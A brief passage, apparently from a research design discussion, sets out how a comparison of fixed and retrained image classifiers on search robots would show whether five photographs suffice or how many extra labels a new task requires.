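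If this share held steady for the fixed classifiers as the search grew, and the robots using them did nearly as well as the control, five photographs would be enough. If it fell for the fixed classifiers but not for the retrained ones, the number of extra labels would show how much work a new task actually requires from the user.
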